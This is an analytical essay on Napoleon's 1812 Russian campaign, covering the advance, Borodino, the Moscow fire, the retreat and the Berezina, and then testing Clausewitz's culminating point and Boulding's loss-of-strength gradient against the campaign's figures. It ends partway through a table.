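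Barclay's army had left Vilna by the time Napoleon arrived on 28 June. Alexander's aide-de-camp Balashov then brought an offer to negotiate if the French withdrew behind the Niemen, which Napoleon took as a sign of fear. He stayed in Vilna for eighteen days, organizing Lithuania and waiting for news that Davout and Jérôme had trapped Bagration. He had put Jérôme under Davout's orders, but Jérôme thought this beneath a king and went home with his guard on 16 July. Davout was strong enough to block Bagration's road at Mogilev, but not to destroy him. Caulaincourt blames Jérôme for the escape, but Napoleon was also partly to blame, since he had left Davout only part of his own corps.

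On 27 July Napoleon found Barclay's army drawn up in front of Vitebsk. He spent the day skirmishing and placing his troops for a great battle the next morning, but by daybreak the Russians had gone. An attack on the afternoon of the 27th might have pinned them down.

Napoleon followed the Russians for a day, then turned back to rest the army. The French writer Chateaubriand wrote that he threw his sword onto the maps and declared that he would stop there. The story is second-hand, but Napoleon did mean to halt. Most of Murat's cavalry regiments had fallen below half strength, and the hospitals had no lint for bandages.

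The halt at Vitebsk gave the army little rest. Within ten days men had to go 40 to 50 km for fodder, and Cossacks and armed peasants killed or captured many of them. Napoleon concluded that he could not rest his troops while the Russian army was so close. On 12 August he set out again, intending to win one battle, winter on the Dvina and the Dnieper, and march on Moscow or St Petersburg in the spring.

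Napoleon missed two more chances at Smolensk. Caulaincourt thought that he could have forced Barclay to fight by attacking 48 hours earlier. Then on 19 August, at Valutino, General Junot could have got round the flank of the Russian rearguard. Murat rode over to urge him on and told him he would win his marshal's baton, but Junot hardly moved. "He is losing the campaign for me," Napoleon said.

### The choice at Smolensk

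While the Russians still held Smolensk, Napoleon told Caulaincourt that if they abandoned it he would drive them back a little and dig in. He would rest the troops, raise Poland in arms and choose later between Moscow and St Petersburg. This delighted Caulaincourt, who thought the Russians wanted to lure the French into the interior and trap them there in the ice. Marshal Berthier, Napoleon's chief of staff, doubted that Napoleon would keep to this plan once he had taken the town. On the day the French entered Smolensk, Napoleon predicted that they would be in Moscow within a month and have peace in six weeks.

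Napoleon had reasonable grounds for going on. He still had 182,000 men in his main force against roughly 120,000 Russians, and that advantage would shrink over the winter as Russian recruits and distant divisions arrived. Smolensk had partly burned down. The Russians had given up that holy city, but they seemed certain to fight for Moscow, also a holy city, about 370 km further on in a straight line.

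Even so, Napoleon wavered for several days. He asked a Russian officer to tell the Tsar that he wanted peace, and the officer answered that he did not think peace possible while the French were on Russian soil. Then Murat reported that Barclay was preparing to fight at Dorogobuzh, 80 km to the east. Napoleon hurried out of Smolensk at one in the morning on 25 August, but the Russians retreated again.

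By Caulaincourt's account, Napoleon reached Moscow more by following a Russian army that always seemed a day away than by deciding to go there. He would plan to march five leagues and end up marching twelve. Each failure to catch the Russians strengthened the case for the next march, because he had counted on a battle to bring peace and had no other way to get it. Going back would have meant admitting that he had lost 100,000 men for nothing, and halting did little to restore his army.

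The march also became easier for many of the men. Beyond Dorogobuzh the towns were burning, but soldiers found flour, brandy and wine in the cellars. Caulaincourt saw chickens and sheep roasting over campfires while generals ate black bread. The horses did worse, and troopers had to leave the fighting on foot because their mounts could go no further.

Near Gzhatsk a captured Cossack told Napoleon that Kutuzov had replaced Barclay. Napoleon was pleased. He reasoned, correctly, that Kutuzov could not give up Moscow without a battle.

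### Borodino

Kutuzov took up a position about 8 km long near the village of Borodino and strengthened it with earthworks. The table gives the usual range of estimates for each side and one detailed count of the men present and engaged.

| | Grande Armée | Russians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of strength | 103,000–135,000 | 125,000–160,000 |
| Present, in a detailed count | 128,000 | 155,200 |
| Engaged, in the same count | 109,500 | 122,200 |
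| Guns | 587 | 637 |
| Killed, wounded and missing | 30,000–42,000 | 40,000–53,000 |

The count of 155,200 Russians includes about 43,000 Cossacks and militia, most of whom did not fight. That leaves about 112,000 regular troops, so Kutuzov had somewhat fewer trained soldiers than Napoleon.

On 5 September the French took a redoubt at Shevardino that covered the Russian left, the weaker end of the line. Davout proposed marching round that flank. According to Caulaincourt, Napoleon feared this would make the Russians retreat again, so he attacked mainly from the front and sent only the small Polish corps round the side. His need for a battle therefore increased his army's losses.

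The fighting began at about six in the morning on 7 September. Davout and Ney repeatedly attacked three earthworks on the Russian left, where Bagration was fatally wounded. In the centre, the Russians held a large redoubt until about three in the afternoon, when French cavalry under Caulaincourt's younger brother Auguste broke in. Auguste was killed in the attack.

A Russian cavalry raid on the French left had delayed the attack on the redoubt. The English translator of Clausewitz's history of the campaign quotes an Italian officer who said the raid also stopped the Guard just as it was advancing. The officer was writing to celebrate the Italian troops who drove off the raid, so he had a motive to exaggerate its importance.

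Towards the end of the day, Napoleon considered sending in the Old Guard to take the last Russian earthworks. Caulaincourt reports that Berthier and Murat talked him out of it. They said that nearly every division had lost its commander and that the Russians were withdrawing in good order. Taking the earthworks would be a setback if it meant losing the Guard, and a failed attack would cancel out the victory. Napoleon kept back some 18,500 men, the only part of the army still intact.

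Napoleon had reason to hold back the Guard at Borodino. He was nearly 800 km from the Niemen, and if the Guard had lost a quarter or a third of its men, like the rest of the army, he would have entered Moscow without a single reliable corps. Many historians nevertheless regard the decision as a great blunder because it allowed Kutuzov's army to escape, and a routed army could not have rebuilt itself that autumn.

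The victory at Borodino opened the road to Moscow but yielded very few prisoners, and Napoleon kept asking where they were. With losses subtracted, he had roughly 86,000 to 98,000 men and Kutuzov had perhaps 59,000 to 72,000 regulars, so for the moment the French advantage had grown. The advantage did not last, because Kutuzov was falling back on his recruits and supplies while Napoleon was moving away from his. Napoleon also had to hold a city and guard a road of more than 900 km, and he would have to beat the same army again if Alexander refused to make peace.

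### The fire

Kutuzov gave up Moscow without another battle, and the French entered on 14 September. Napoleon waited about two hours at the gate for a delegation of city officials that never came. Perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 of the city's roughly 270,000 inhabitants had stayed, along with at least 10,000 sick and wounded Russian soldiers.

That night the bazaar caught fire. Fires broke out in several districts the next night, and a strong wind spread them. Napoleon left the Kremlin for a palace outside the city on 16 September and returned on the 18th, by which time most of Moscow had burned.

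The French blamed Rostopchin, the governor, for the fire, and most historians agree that he was probably responsible. Caulaincourt saw fuses of identical make in different buildings. Someone had removed or disabled the city's fire engines. The French caught men in police uniform setting fires, and the men said they were acting on orders. One police officer had predicted the fire before it spread. Rostopchin also burned down his own country house and left a notice saying so.

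However, these confessions came from prisoners who could expect a firing squad, and Napoleon badly wanted to clear his army of blame before he asked for peace. Caulaincourt mentions that the French shot eight or ten people, while others put the number as high as 400. Rostopchin denied the charge in a pamphlet in 1823, and Tolstoy argued in *War and Peace* that an abandoned wooden city full of soldiers was bound to burn. Rostopchin's men very likely started some of the fires, and looters, campfires and the wind may account for much of the rest.

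### Five weeks of waiting

The army still had food after the fire. The grain and fodder warehouses along the river survived, the cellars held plenty of wine and brandy, and soldiers dug potatoes and cut cabbages outside the city. The surgeon Larrey estimated that Moscow had enough food for six months. Caulaincourt says that in the first two days the troops gathered enough hay for several months.

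But each corps kept the hay it found, and the army lacked the wagons and men to share it out. Foraging further afield had become slow and dangerous, and by October Murat was reporting daily losses among his horsemen at the outposts far to the south-west. Caulaincourt puts the army at 95,000 men with 500 guns, but it had horses for only a little more than half of the guns.

Caulaincourt says everything was ready for a withdrawal after the fire, until Murat's reports changed Napoleon's mind. Murat believed the Russian army was falling apart on the road to Kazan and the Cossacks were about to desert. He was actually following a screen of Cossacks, whose officers flattered him so well that he gave them his watch and jewels. Behind this screen, Kutuzov had marched by night round the south of Moscow to the Kaluga road.

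Napoleon now tried several times to negotiate peace with Alexander, who never replied. He let Tutolmin, the head of the Moscow orphanage, send a courier to St Petersburg with word that he wanted peace. He gave a letter for the Tsar to Yakovlev, a landowner stranded in the city. At the beginning of October he asked Caulaincourt to go himself, but Caulaincourt refused, arguing that Alexander would not have sacrificed Moscow to sign a peace in its ruins. General Lauriston went instead. Kutuzov received him politely and promised to pass on the message, but refused to let him through. In mid-October Napoleon sent Lauriston again to propose an armistice.

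Napoleon told himself that the Russians were silent because they expected harsh terms. Caulaincourt thought that Napoleon's repeated messages showed the Russians how much trouble he was in and encouraged them to fight on. In July, Napoleon had likewise taken Balashov's offer as a sign that the Russians were in trouble.

He also had political reasons to wait. He believed Europe would see leaving without a peace as a defeat, and he told his closest advisers that Austria and Prussia would become dangerous enemies after the slightest setback. The weather was unusually mild, and he teased Caulaincourt about his stories of the Russian winter. When the army's intendant-general, Dumas, estimated that a convoy of wounded would need fifty days to reach the Niemen, Napoleon grew angry and disputed the figure.

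Kutuzov had camped at Tarutino, about 75 km south-west of Moscow, where he protected the stores at Kaluga and the arms factories at Tula. Recruits, horses and new Cossack regiments joined him there. By the time he set out after Napoleon he had about 120,000 men, compared with the 103,000 who left Moscow with Napoleon, though the Russian total probably included many Cossacks. He had agreed with Lauriston only that the outposts would stop firing at each other, so his Cossacks were still free to raid the Smolensk road. Because of this informal truce, Murat stayed where he was, although Napoleon had authorized him to fall back to a safer position. The Russians surprised him near Tarutino on 18 October, and Napoleon left Moscow the next day.

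### Which decisions could have saved the army?

Caulaincourt favored stopping at Smolensk. Jelineo also blames ambition for the advance beyond Vitebsk. Stopping at Smolensk would have spared the army Borodino, the march to Moscow and the first two fifths of the way back, so it would probably have saved many thousands of lives. But it would have been difficult, because the men would have had to spread out over a very large area to find food, with the Russian army close by.

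Clausewitz argued in *On War* that the march on Moscow was the only plan that could have worked, because Napoleon could win only if Alexander lost his nerve. He blamed its failure mainly on the firmness of the Russian government and people. But he also thought Napoleon should have started earlier, taken better care of his men and left Moscow sooner.

On the journey home, Napoleon himself told Caulaincourt that everything had gone wrong "because I stayed too long at Moscow", and that he should have left four days after he arrived, according to the Hoover Institution. By Dumas's estimate, an army that left Moscow on 18 September would have reached the Niemen around 7 November, and one that left on 19 October would have reached it around 8 December. Leaving on the earlier date would have spared the army most of the severe cold and given Kutuzov little time to rebuild his own. Napoleon also claimed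 that if he had left early, the Tsar would have accepted a generous peace from him at Vitebsk. That is much harder to believe, since Alexander had answered none of his offers from Moscow.

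## What destroyed the army on the way back?

Napoleon marched out of Moscow on 19 October with 103,000 men under arms, some 500 guns and thousands of carriages and carts, many of them full of loot. Eight weeks later, only 1,600 armed men of his main force recrossed the Niemen. Hunger, the death of the horses, Russian attacks and cold all helped destroy the army, and their relative importance changed from stage to stage of the retreat.

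| Date | Place | Men under arms | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October | Moscow | 103,000 | Fine |
| 3 November | Vyazma | 70,000–75,000 | Mild days, cold nights |
| 14 November | Smolensk | Nearly 60,000, with reinforcements | −26 °C, then a thaw |
| 19 November | Orsha | 25,000 | Thaw |
| 26–28 November | Berezina | 47,000, with two fresh corps | Frost returning, −25 °C on the 28th |
| 14 December | Niemen | 1,600 | −33 °C on 7 December |

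The figures for Moscow and the Niemen come from Clausewitz, and the others from Foord. The Vyazma figure is the roughest. Foord's numbers for the corps that fought there add up to about 50,000, and the Guard and Junot's corps, which were ahead, may have had another 20,000 to 25,000. The temperatures are Minard's, converted to Celsius. Some are probably several degrees too low, as his reading for 7 December seems to be.

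### Back to the stripped road

Historians disagree about whether Napoleon ever meant to retreat through the country to the south, which the armies had not stripped. Clausewitz thought it impossible, because there were no magazines on the road from Kaluga through Yelnya to Smolensk and the army would have starved in a week. He believed Napoleon only wanted to drive Kutuzov back, since Kutuzov's camp at Tarutino was three marches nearer to Smolensk than Moscow was. Francis Egerton, Clausewitz's English translator, pointed to a dispatch of 24 October, the day of the fighting at Maloyaroslavets, in which Napoleon ordered Marshal Victor to send troops through Yelnya, if possible, to meet the army on the Kaluga road. That order is hard to explain unless Napoleon intended to come that way.

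When Napoleon turned north on 26 October, Kutuzov was also retreating. He feared that the French would slip round him towards Kaluga, and later guessed that they were heading for Vitebsk. His mistakes gave Napoleon a head start. For the first week, the French rear was pressed mainly by Cossacks and a single infantry division, yet the French army was already disintegrating.

The army had returned to a road that two armies had used in the summer. masswerk points out that Minard's map puts the way back well to the south of the way out, which hides how far the army had to cross land it had already stripped. Beyond Mozhaysk the horses ate thatch and dead leaves, and hundreds died every day. The leading corps burned villages as they left, so the men behind them had no shelter. On 28 October Davout, who commanded the rearguard, begged Napoleon to stop the burning.

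About 1,500 wounded men were still in the hospitals near Borodino. Napoleon ordered every private carriage to take one or two of them. Foord writes that the drivers abandoned them at the first opportunity and that probably none reached Smolensk. By 3 November the army had eaten almost everything it had brought from Moscow. Napoleon was still six days from Smolensk, and Ney's corps was eleven days away.

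### Vyazma

Napoleon reached Vyazma with the Guard on 31 October, when his column was nearly 110 km long. The town had a small store of bread, biscuit, flour and rice. The leading troops looted the store and wrecked much of the town, and the corps behind them got neither the food nor the shelter.

On 3 November General Miloradovich, who led Kutuzov's vanguard, cut the road between Davout and Vyazma. He had just over 30,000 men, against about 50,000 French and allied troops in the area. But the French horses were too worn out to move the guns, and only Ney's men were still in good order. Eugène and the Poles turned back and helped Davout through. The French lost about 4,000 killed and wounded and 2,000 prisoners, besides thousands of stragglers, while the Russians lost perhaps 2,500 men. Kutuzov was 8 km away with the main army and did not move the next day, although an attack might well have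 destroyed the rearguard.

Davout's corps had once been the best disciplined in the army. Its state shocked Ney, and Napoleon put Ney in charge of the rearguard. Ney's own corps had taken little part in the sack of Moscow, which may be one reason it held together longer.

### How one loss led to the next

Snowstorms and gales struck on 6 and 7 November. Almost nobody had fitted their horses with studded shoes to grip ice, so the horses fell by the hundred on the trodden snow and could not get up. The Polish cavalry had fitted them, and the Polish corps saved a large part of its artillery, though only about 800 of its private soldiers were still in the ranks at Smolensk.

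The army had 15,000 mounted men when it left Moscow and about 5,500 at Smolensk, including 2,500 badly mounted men of the Guard. As Napoleon approached the Berezina, the Guard had 1,500 mounted men left, and the rest of the army that had come from Moscow had a few hundred.

Foraging had been dangerous in the summer, and without cavalry to protect the foragers it became almost impossible, so the army had to live on what it carried and what it could find along the road. As the draft horses died, the men abandoned the wagons, and stragglers plundered the food in them. The soldiers ate the dead horses, and some were so hungry that they killed horses that could still pull a load.

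As in the summer, hungry men left their regiments to look after themselves. Foord believes that deserters who lived by robbery did more than anything else to destroy the army. Some officers held a similar view. De Fezensac, who commanded a regiment under Ney, had his men drive able-bodied stragglers away from the campfires.

Most stragglers were sick, wounded or exhausted men, not robbers. Once they lost their units, they had no officer to draw rations for them and no comrades to protect them. They also filled the road, and the regiments had to push through them, which slowed the march and gave the Russians more time to catch up. Foord adds that Russian scouts often mistook the crowd for fighting troops, which made Kutuzov more cautious than he needed to be.

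### Smolensk and Krasny

The supplies at Smolensk were supposed to save the army. The magazines held enough flour, grain and brandy for several days, but Cossacks took most of the roughly 1,500 cattle in nearby villages. Crowds of stragglers reached the town before the organised troops. Ségur wrote that supply officials had to account for the food and would give it only to regiments, so they turned stragglers away. This rule, sensible in an ordinary campaign, left a large part of the army without food and gave the hungriest men a reason to break into the magazines.

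Napoleon ordered fifteen days' rations for the Guard and six for everyone else. On 13 November Eugène's men stormed the stores while officials were handing out food. Davout's men did the same the next day, and between them they spoiled or wasted a good part of the supplies. Ney's corps, which had been protecting all of them, arrived last with about 4,000 of the 11,000 men who had left Moscow, and had to search for scraps.

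The army left 140 guns in Smolensk because it had no horses to pull them. The Guard's artillery, which had the best horse teams, took 22 hours to cover the first 21 km beyond the town.

Napoleon then sent his corps down the road to Krasny a day or so apart, between 14 and 17 November, although Kutuzov had nearly 70,000 regular troops close to that road. Napoleon may not have known how close they were. Miloradovich blocked the road in front of Eugène on the 16th, and Eugène lost about a third of his 6,000 men before getting round the Russians in the dark. The next day Napoleon turned back with the Guard and held off the Russians until Davout could pass. Kutuzov greatly overestimated the Guard and held back the troops he had sent to cut the road behind it until too late.

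The rest of the army could not wait for Ney. On 18 November he attacked the Russians across a ravine, failed, and led what was left of his force over the Dnieper that night. The ice held the men but broke under the first vehicles, so he had to leave his guns, wagons and wounded. Fewer than 1,500 of his armed men rejoined the army near Orsha.

Foord puts French losses in action around Krasny at about 10,000 men. The Russians claimed more than 26,000 prisoners, but he thinks at least half of them were stragglers. The French also lost more than 200 guns in these days, about half of them on the field and the rest abandoned.

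### Vitebsk and Minsk

Meanwhile, two Russian armies were closing in on the magazines further west. General Wittgenstein, who had guarded the road to St Petersburg all summer, drove St Cyr out of Polotsk on 20 October. Victor's corps, which Napoleon had placed around Smolensk as his main reserve, had to go north to help St Cyr. In early November Victor moved away from the road to Vitebsk, and on the 7th a Russian detachment took the town and its stores.

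Eugène's corps was on its way there at the time. Napoleon had sent it north from Dorogobuzh to support Victor. On 9 November it had to wade the icy river Vop and left about 60 guns and most of its baggage on the far bank. It reached Smolensk with no more than 20 of its roughly 100 guns.

The magazine at Minsk was much larger. Admiral Chichagov was marching towards it with 33,000 men from the south, where he had commanded the army that fought the Ottomans. An Austrian corps under Prince Schwarzenberg should have stopped him, but another Russian force attacked the Saxons serving with Schwarzenberg, and he turned back to rescue them. Nobody had fortified Minsk, and only a few thousand men were available to defend it. The Russians entered on 16 November and found two million rations.

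At Orsha, three days later, Napoleon had about 25,000 soldiers and perhaps 40,000 stragglers and civilians with him. Orsha had food for only a few days, while the Minsk magazine could have fed all of them for a month.

The army also had a train of 60 pontoons, boats used to build floating bridges. Napoleon needed the horses that pulled them for his guns, so he ordered his men to burn the pontoons. General Eblé, who commanded the bridge-builders, asked to keep fifteen but was refused. The French still held the bridge over the Berezina at Borisov, which made the decision less reckless than it looks. But Chichagov had already taken Minsk and was marching on that bridge, and his vanguard captured it on 21 November. Two days later Oudinot drove the Russians out of the town, but they broke the bridge as they withdrew across the river.

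### The Berezina

A thaw had melted the ice on the Berezina, so the army could not walk across. The thaw had also raised the water at the Studianka ford, some 13 km above Borisov, from about 1.1 to 1.5 metres. General Corbineau, one of Oudinot's cavalry commanders, had crossed there a few days earlier, guided by a peasant.

Oudinot pretended to prepare a crossing elsewhere, and Wittgenstein and Kutuzov both wrote to Chichagov suggesting that Napoleon would turn south. On 25 November Chichagov marched downstream with most of his army. The general he left near Studianka also began to withdraw, and failed to destroy the long wooden bridges that carried the road to Vilna through the marshes beyond. If he had burned them, the French might have crossed the river and still been trapped.

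Russians have usually blamed Chichagov for letting Napoleon escape. Egerton, working from Clausewitz's account, thought Kutuzov was more at fault because he had sent the wrong information and could have brought up his own troops in time. Foord agrees, and also blames Wittgenstein for following Victor slowly despite having about twice as many men.

Eblé had saved two field forges, some charcoal and a few wagons of tools, and had made each of his men carry a tool from Smolensk. On the morning of 26 November about 400 bridge-builders went into the freezing water up to their shoulders, in fifteen-minute shifts. They built two bridges on wooden trestles. The one for troops was ready at one in the afternoon, and a heavier one for guns and wagons opened at four. The heavy bridge broke three times in its first 26 hours and was out of use for nine of them. About five sixths of the men who built the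 bridges died.

Foord counts 47,000 soldiers at the Berezina, of whom 24,500 belonged to Victor's and Oudinot's corps, which had never gone to Moscow. Chambray puts the whole army at only about 31,000. Either way, Napoleon could hardly have fought his way across without these two corps.

Most of the organised troops from Moscow had crossed the river by the morning of the 28th. Thousands of stragglers had reached the bank on the 27th, and Eblé tried to persuade them to cross that night, but most lit fires and stayed where they were. The same night, one of Victor's divisions took the wrong fork in the road from Borisov and ran into Wittgenstein's army, and the French lost another 4,000 men.

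On 28 November the Russians attacked on both banks of the Berezina. Their guns fired into the crowd at the bridges. People fought to get across, and many fell into the river or died under wagon wheels. Victor held off Wittgenstein until dark and crossed during the night. The next morning Eblé burned the bridges to stop the pursuit, with thousands of people still on the far side. Estimates of the losses at the crossing vary from about 25,000 to 50,000, mostly because nobody knows how many stragglers there were.

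### Vilna and Kovno

Napoleon left the army at Smorgoni on 5 December and travelled to Paris by sledge with Caulaincourt. A month earlier he had learned that a General Malet had tried to seize power in Paris, and he needed to raise a new army before Prussia and Austria turned against him. These were good reasons, but his departure removed the one man everyone still obeyed. Murat took command but could not restore order.

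The first men reached Vilna on about 8 December. Ségur wrote that the town had bread and flour for 100,000 men for forty days, and nearly as much meat. That is some four million rations, enough to feed the few tens of thousands who arrived for several months. But the officials did not know how badly off the army was, and they feared being held responsible for the stores, so they asked for formal reports of numbers from regiments that no longer existed. By the time they gave way, the men were looting and the Russians were at the gates, and food that would have saved thousands of lives a week earlier stayed in the warehouses.

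The army left Vilna on 10 December, leaving behind more than 20,000 sick and exhausted men, many of whom died in the town's hospitals and streets. A few kilometres on, the road climbed an icy hill that the horses could not manage, and the men abandoned their last guns and much of the army's treasure there. Kovno had large stores, including spirits, and some of the men who broke into them drank until they collapsed and froze. Ney held the bridge with a small rearguard and crossed the Niemen on 14 December.

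The Russians captured the magazines at Vitebsk and Minsk, and the French themselves plundered those at Vyazma and Smolensk. At Vilna the food was safe and plentiful, but there was hardly an organised army left to receive it.

### Was it the winter?

In his bulletin of 3 December, Napoleon blamed the cold. He told the public that his army had been in good condition until 6 November and that frost had then killed more than 30,000 horses in a few days. This account suited him because he could not be blamed for the weather. Denis Davydov, who had raided the French supply lines, later disputed it in an essay, arguing that the French had suffered heavy losses in fairly mild weather. He also had a motive, since he wanted Russian soldiers to get the credit.

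In *Fighting the Russians in Winter*, a study for the US Army's staff college, Chew (1981) argues that winter did not defeat Napoleon. He notes that the army's main body, at least 378,000 men by his count, shrank by half in the first eight weeks, and that the retreat began before the first severe frosts in late October and the first snow on 5 November. Clausewitz's narrower count gives a smaller loss for those weeks, but still shows two thirds of the men gone by Moscow. The army lost roughly another 30,000 between Moscow and Vyazma, and perhaps a quarter of the original number were still under arms when the snow came.

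The army's strength fell fastest in the middle of the retreat, during a thaw. Between Smolensk and Orsha it dropped from nearly 60,000 to about 25,000 in five or six days. The weather still contributed to these losses, because frost the week before had killed many of the horses the army needed at Krasny, and wet snow exhausted the men nearly as much as the cold had.

The Russians marched through the same weather and also lost heavily. According to the Russian historian Buturlin, Kutuzov's army lost 30,000 men to fatigue and hardship in the month after Maloyaroslavets, about a quarter of its strength. Foord describes these troops as well clothed and fairly well fed, although many of them were young. The French had lost more than three quarters of their strength by Orsha. Cold and hard marching could therefore badly weaken even an army with food and coats, but hunger, disorder and Russian attacks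 probably explain most of the difference in losses.

The cold was deadliest after the Berezina. Early in December the temperature fell to −30 °C or below at night, and Caulaincourt remembered that men who fell asleep beside the road were as good as dead. General Loison's division, mostly young recruits, came out from Vilna to meet the retreating army, so it had not starved on the road from Moscow or fought at Krasny. By a common account, it lost 12,000 of its 15,000 men in three days without a battle. The numbers may be too high, and inexperience and the confusion of the retreat must have played some part, but only the cold could explain most of the loss.

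Chew himself accepts that snow and severe frost added greatly to the casualties, and this probably understates their effect on the fresh troops who joined the retreat in its last weeks. Many men in Victor's and Oudinot's corps were still fit when they reached the Berezina. Two weeks later, most of those who had survived the crossing were dead, captured or too sick to fight.

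## Does the campaign show that strength falls with distance?

The 1812 campaign suggests that armies weaken as they move away from their bases, but its figures do not cleanly separate the effect of distance from other causes. Napoleon reached Moscow with about a third of his main force, and almost none of it came home. Clausewitz, in *On War*, largely held the view that distance weakens armies. He wrote that the campaign showed, as if through a magnifying glass, the effects of drawing an invader into the interior, and that the same thing had happened elsewhere on a smaller scale. But he treated distance as only one of several causes.

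### Why an attack weakens

In Book VII of *On War, vol. 3*, Clausewitz listed seven reasons why an attacker loses strength as he advances. His chapter does little more than list them, so the table adds what each amounted to in 1812 and what it mostly depends on.

| Clausewitz's cause | In 1812 | Depends mostly on |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has to occupy territory | Garrisons in the towns from Vilna to Moscow | Area taken |
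| He has to guard the road behind him | 27,000 men of the main force on detachment by Borodino | Length of the road |
| He loses men in action and through sickness | 198,000 men missing by Moscow, more than two thirds of them through wastage | Time, living conditions, battles |
| His depots are far away | Wagons from Kovno could deliver little beyond Vitebsk | Distance |
| He has to besiege or blockade fortresses | Only Riga mattered, far away on the Baltic | Number of fortresses |
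| His side relaxes its efforts | Perhaps the weeks in Moscow | Morale and politics |
| His allies desert him | The Prussians, once the army had gone | Politics |

Of these causes, only the need to guard the road and the distance from the depots depend directly on how far the army has gone. The last cause came too late to matter, because General York, who commanded the Prussian troops on the northern flank, did not make his separate truce with the Russians until the end of December. Clausewitz helped to arrange the truce from the Russian side.

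Clausewitz thought that the Russians could have taken much more advantage of Napoleon's need to detach troops. If they had retreated from Smolensk towards Kaluga, they would have left the road to Moscow open. If Napoleon had then sent 40,000 men to take the city, he would have had about 90,000 men for the main battle instead of 130,000, and the Russians would have outnumbered him by 30,000.

An attacker can also gain strength. He captures supply depots, eats the enemy's food, and takes provinces that would have supplied enemy recruits. He may frighten the enemy or its allies into giving up. Clausewitz believed the losses usually outweigh these gains, partly because captured provinces affect the fighting only slowly. He compared an advancing army to a lamp whose oil sinks further below the flame. Conquered territory can provide some food, but replacements, especially men, have to come from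 home.

An attacker weakened in this way still wins, however many men he has lost, if he is the stronger side when the enemy makes peace. Clausewitz gave the French campaigns in Austria and Prussia as examples of the same weakening, and Napoleon won those.

### The culminating point

Clausewitz thought that few attacks lead directly to peace. Most reach a point at which the attacker has just enough strength left to defend what he has taken and wait for peace. Clausewitz called this the culminating point. If the attacker goes past it, the enemy strikes back, usually with much more force than the original attack.

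Clausewitz held that defence is the stronger form of war, but that an invader who halts deep in a foreign country defends poorly, so halting is dangerous even for an army still strong enough to attack. A defender normally has four advantages: the ground, a prepared theatre of war, the support of the people, and the chance to wait while his enemy hesitates. The invader keeps only the first in full. He has prepared little there, the people are against him, and his presence gives the enemy a strong reason to act. Napoleon was in this position at Vitebsk and at Moscow, where he kept losing foragers while the army was supposed to be resting.

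Comparing the sizes of the two main armies gives a rough idea of when Napoleon passed his culminating point. The first Russian figure is Clausewitz's count of the armies of Barclay and Bagration.

| Date | Main force | Russians facing it | French advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niemen, late June | 301,000 | 140,000 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Smolensk, mid-August | 182,000 | 120,000 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Borodino, before the battle | 130,000 | 112,000 regulars | 1.2 to 1 |
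| Moscow, mid-September | 90,000 | 59,000–72,000 regulars | 1.3–1.5 to 1 |
| Leaving Moscow, 19 October | 103,000 | About 120,000, probably with many Cossacks | 0.9 to 1 |

Napoleon lost most of his advantage on the march, but the balance turned against him only during the five weeks he stayed in Moscow. Both armies grew in that time, but Kutuzov's grew much faster. Distance still mattered, because Kutuzov was close to his recruits and Napoleon was 900 km from the Niemen.

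These ratios leave out the 900 km of road that Napoleon had to hold. Including it would probably put his culminating point earlier, perhaps at Smolensk, where he was already short of guards. Clausewitz admitted that a general near this point can only guess where it is. He also thought an attacker can pass it without noticing because, like a horse pulling a load uphill, he may find it easier to keep going than to stop. Caulaincourt saw something close to this on the road beyond Smolensk.

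### Boulding's gradient

The economist Kenneth Boulding expressed a similar idea geometrically in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). Boulding was a peace activist, but according to Military Strategy Magazine he wanted to contribute reasoned arguments to the debate about the Cold War arms race. He thought it made more sense for the United States to station forces in Europe than to build more missiles at home.

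Anderton and Carter (2012), in *Geography and Technology of Conflict*, describe his basic model. Two rivals, A and B, each have a home base on a line. The base may be a capital city or, for a rebel group, a hideout in the mountains. Each side is strongest at its base, and its usable strength falls steadily with distance. The loss-of-strength gradient is the rate of that fall. If A has strength H at home and loses g for every kilometre, its strength at distance d is

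S(d) = H − g·d.

If B's base is L kilometres away, B's strength at the same place is H′ − g′·(L − d), where H′ and g′ are B's own strength and gradient. The two sides are equally strong at

d* = (H − H′ + g′·L) / (g + g′).

A and B are each stronger on their own side of that point. If H − g·L is greater than H′, A is stronger even at B's base, so B cannot match it anywhere between the two bases. Boulding's diagram, as reproduced in Military Strategy Magazine, includes this case.

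The main force lost 105,500 men in the 527 km to Smolensk, or about 200 per kilometre. If it had kept losing men at this rate while the Russians stayed at 120,000, the two armies would have been equal about 900 km from the Niemen, almost exactly at Moscow. The match with Moscow is partly luck, because both armies lost tens of thousands of men at Borodino and Kutuzov then rebuilt his.

In the basic model, each side has one base. If a side adds a forward base at distance b, its strength beyond that point is F − g·(d − b), where F is the force that the forward base can support. This was Boulding's reason for wanting troops in Europe. Napoleon also set up magazines along his road, but these could only feed the men he had, and replacements still had to march from Germany and Poland. Victor's corps around Smolensk was the closest he had to a forward base for troops, but it had gone north before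 the army came back.

The model also treats all kilometres alike. Boats could carry stores most of the way from Danzig to Kovno, so those 340 km may have weakened the army less than the first 90 km beyond the frontier. Boulding saw in the 1960s that cheaper transport and longer-ranged weapons were changing the gradient. Military Wiki reports the opposing view that any reduction in the gradient is only temporary. Scholars of international relations still disagree about how to measure power. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, argues that comparisons of states' relative power are wrong if they ignore the gradient.

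### Distance or time?

Boulding's straight line removes the same number of men for every kilometre. It is at least as plausible that an army loses the same share of its remaining men, because a smaller army has fewer men left to fall sick. The formula is then

S(d) = H·e^(−k·d).

At Smolensk, after 527 km, 195,500 of the 301,000 men were left, counting those on detachment. That is 65%, so k is about 0.00082, and the army lost about 8% of its remaining men every 100 km. The loss rate can also be calculated per day. The next table projects the losses from both rates to Moscow, 900 km and 82 days from the Niemen.

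| If the army kept losing | Men left at Moscow |
|---|---|
| The same number per km | 121,000 |
| The same share per km | 144,000 |
| The same number per day | 135,000 |
| The same share per day | 152,000 |
| Clausewitz's totals | 103,000 |

The 103,000 consist of 90,000 men in the ranks at Moscow and 13,000 on detachment. The army that marched out of the city in October also numbered 103,000, but this is a coincidence.

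All four predictions are too high. The one that assumes the army kept losing the same share of its men per kilometre is 41,000 too high, and the one that assumes it kept losing the same number per day is 32,000 too high. Losses at Borodino, usually put at 30,000 to 42,000, could explain either error equally well, so the figures don't show which assumption is right.

Excluding all battle losses does not settle the question. The main force lost about 95,000 men to wastage before Smolensk. It then lost another 92,500, including some 15,000 who fell at Smolensk and Valutino. How much of the remainder was wastage depends on how many fell at Borodino.

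| | Niemen to Smolensk | Smolensk to Moscow, if Borodino cost 30,000 | Smolensk to Moscow, if Borodino cost 42,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
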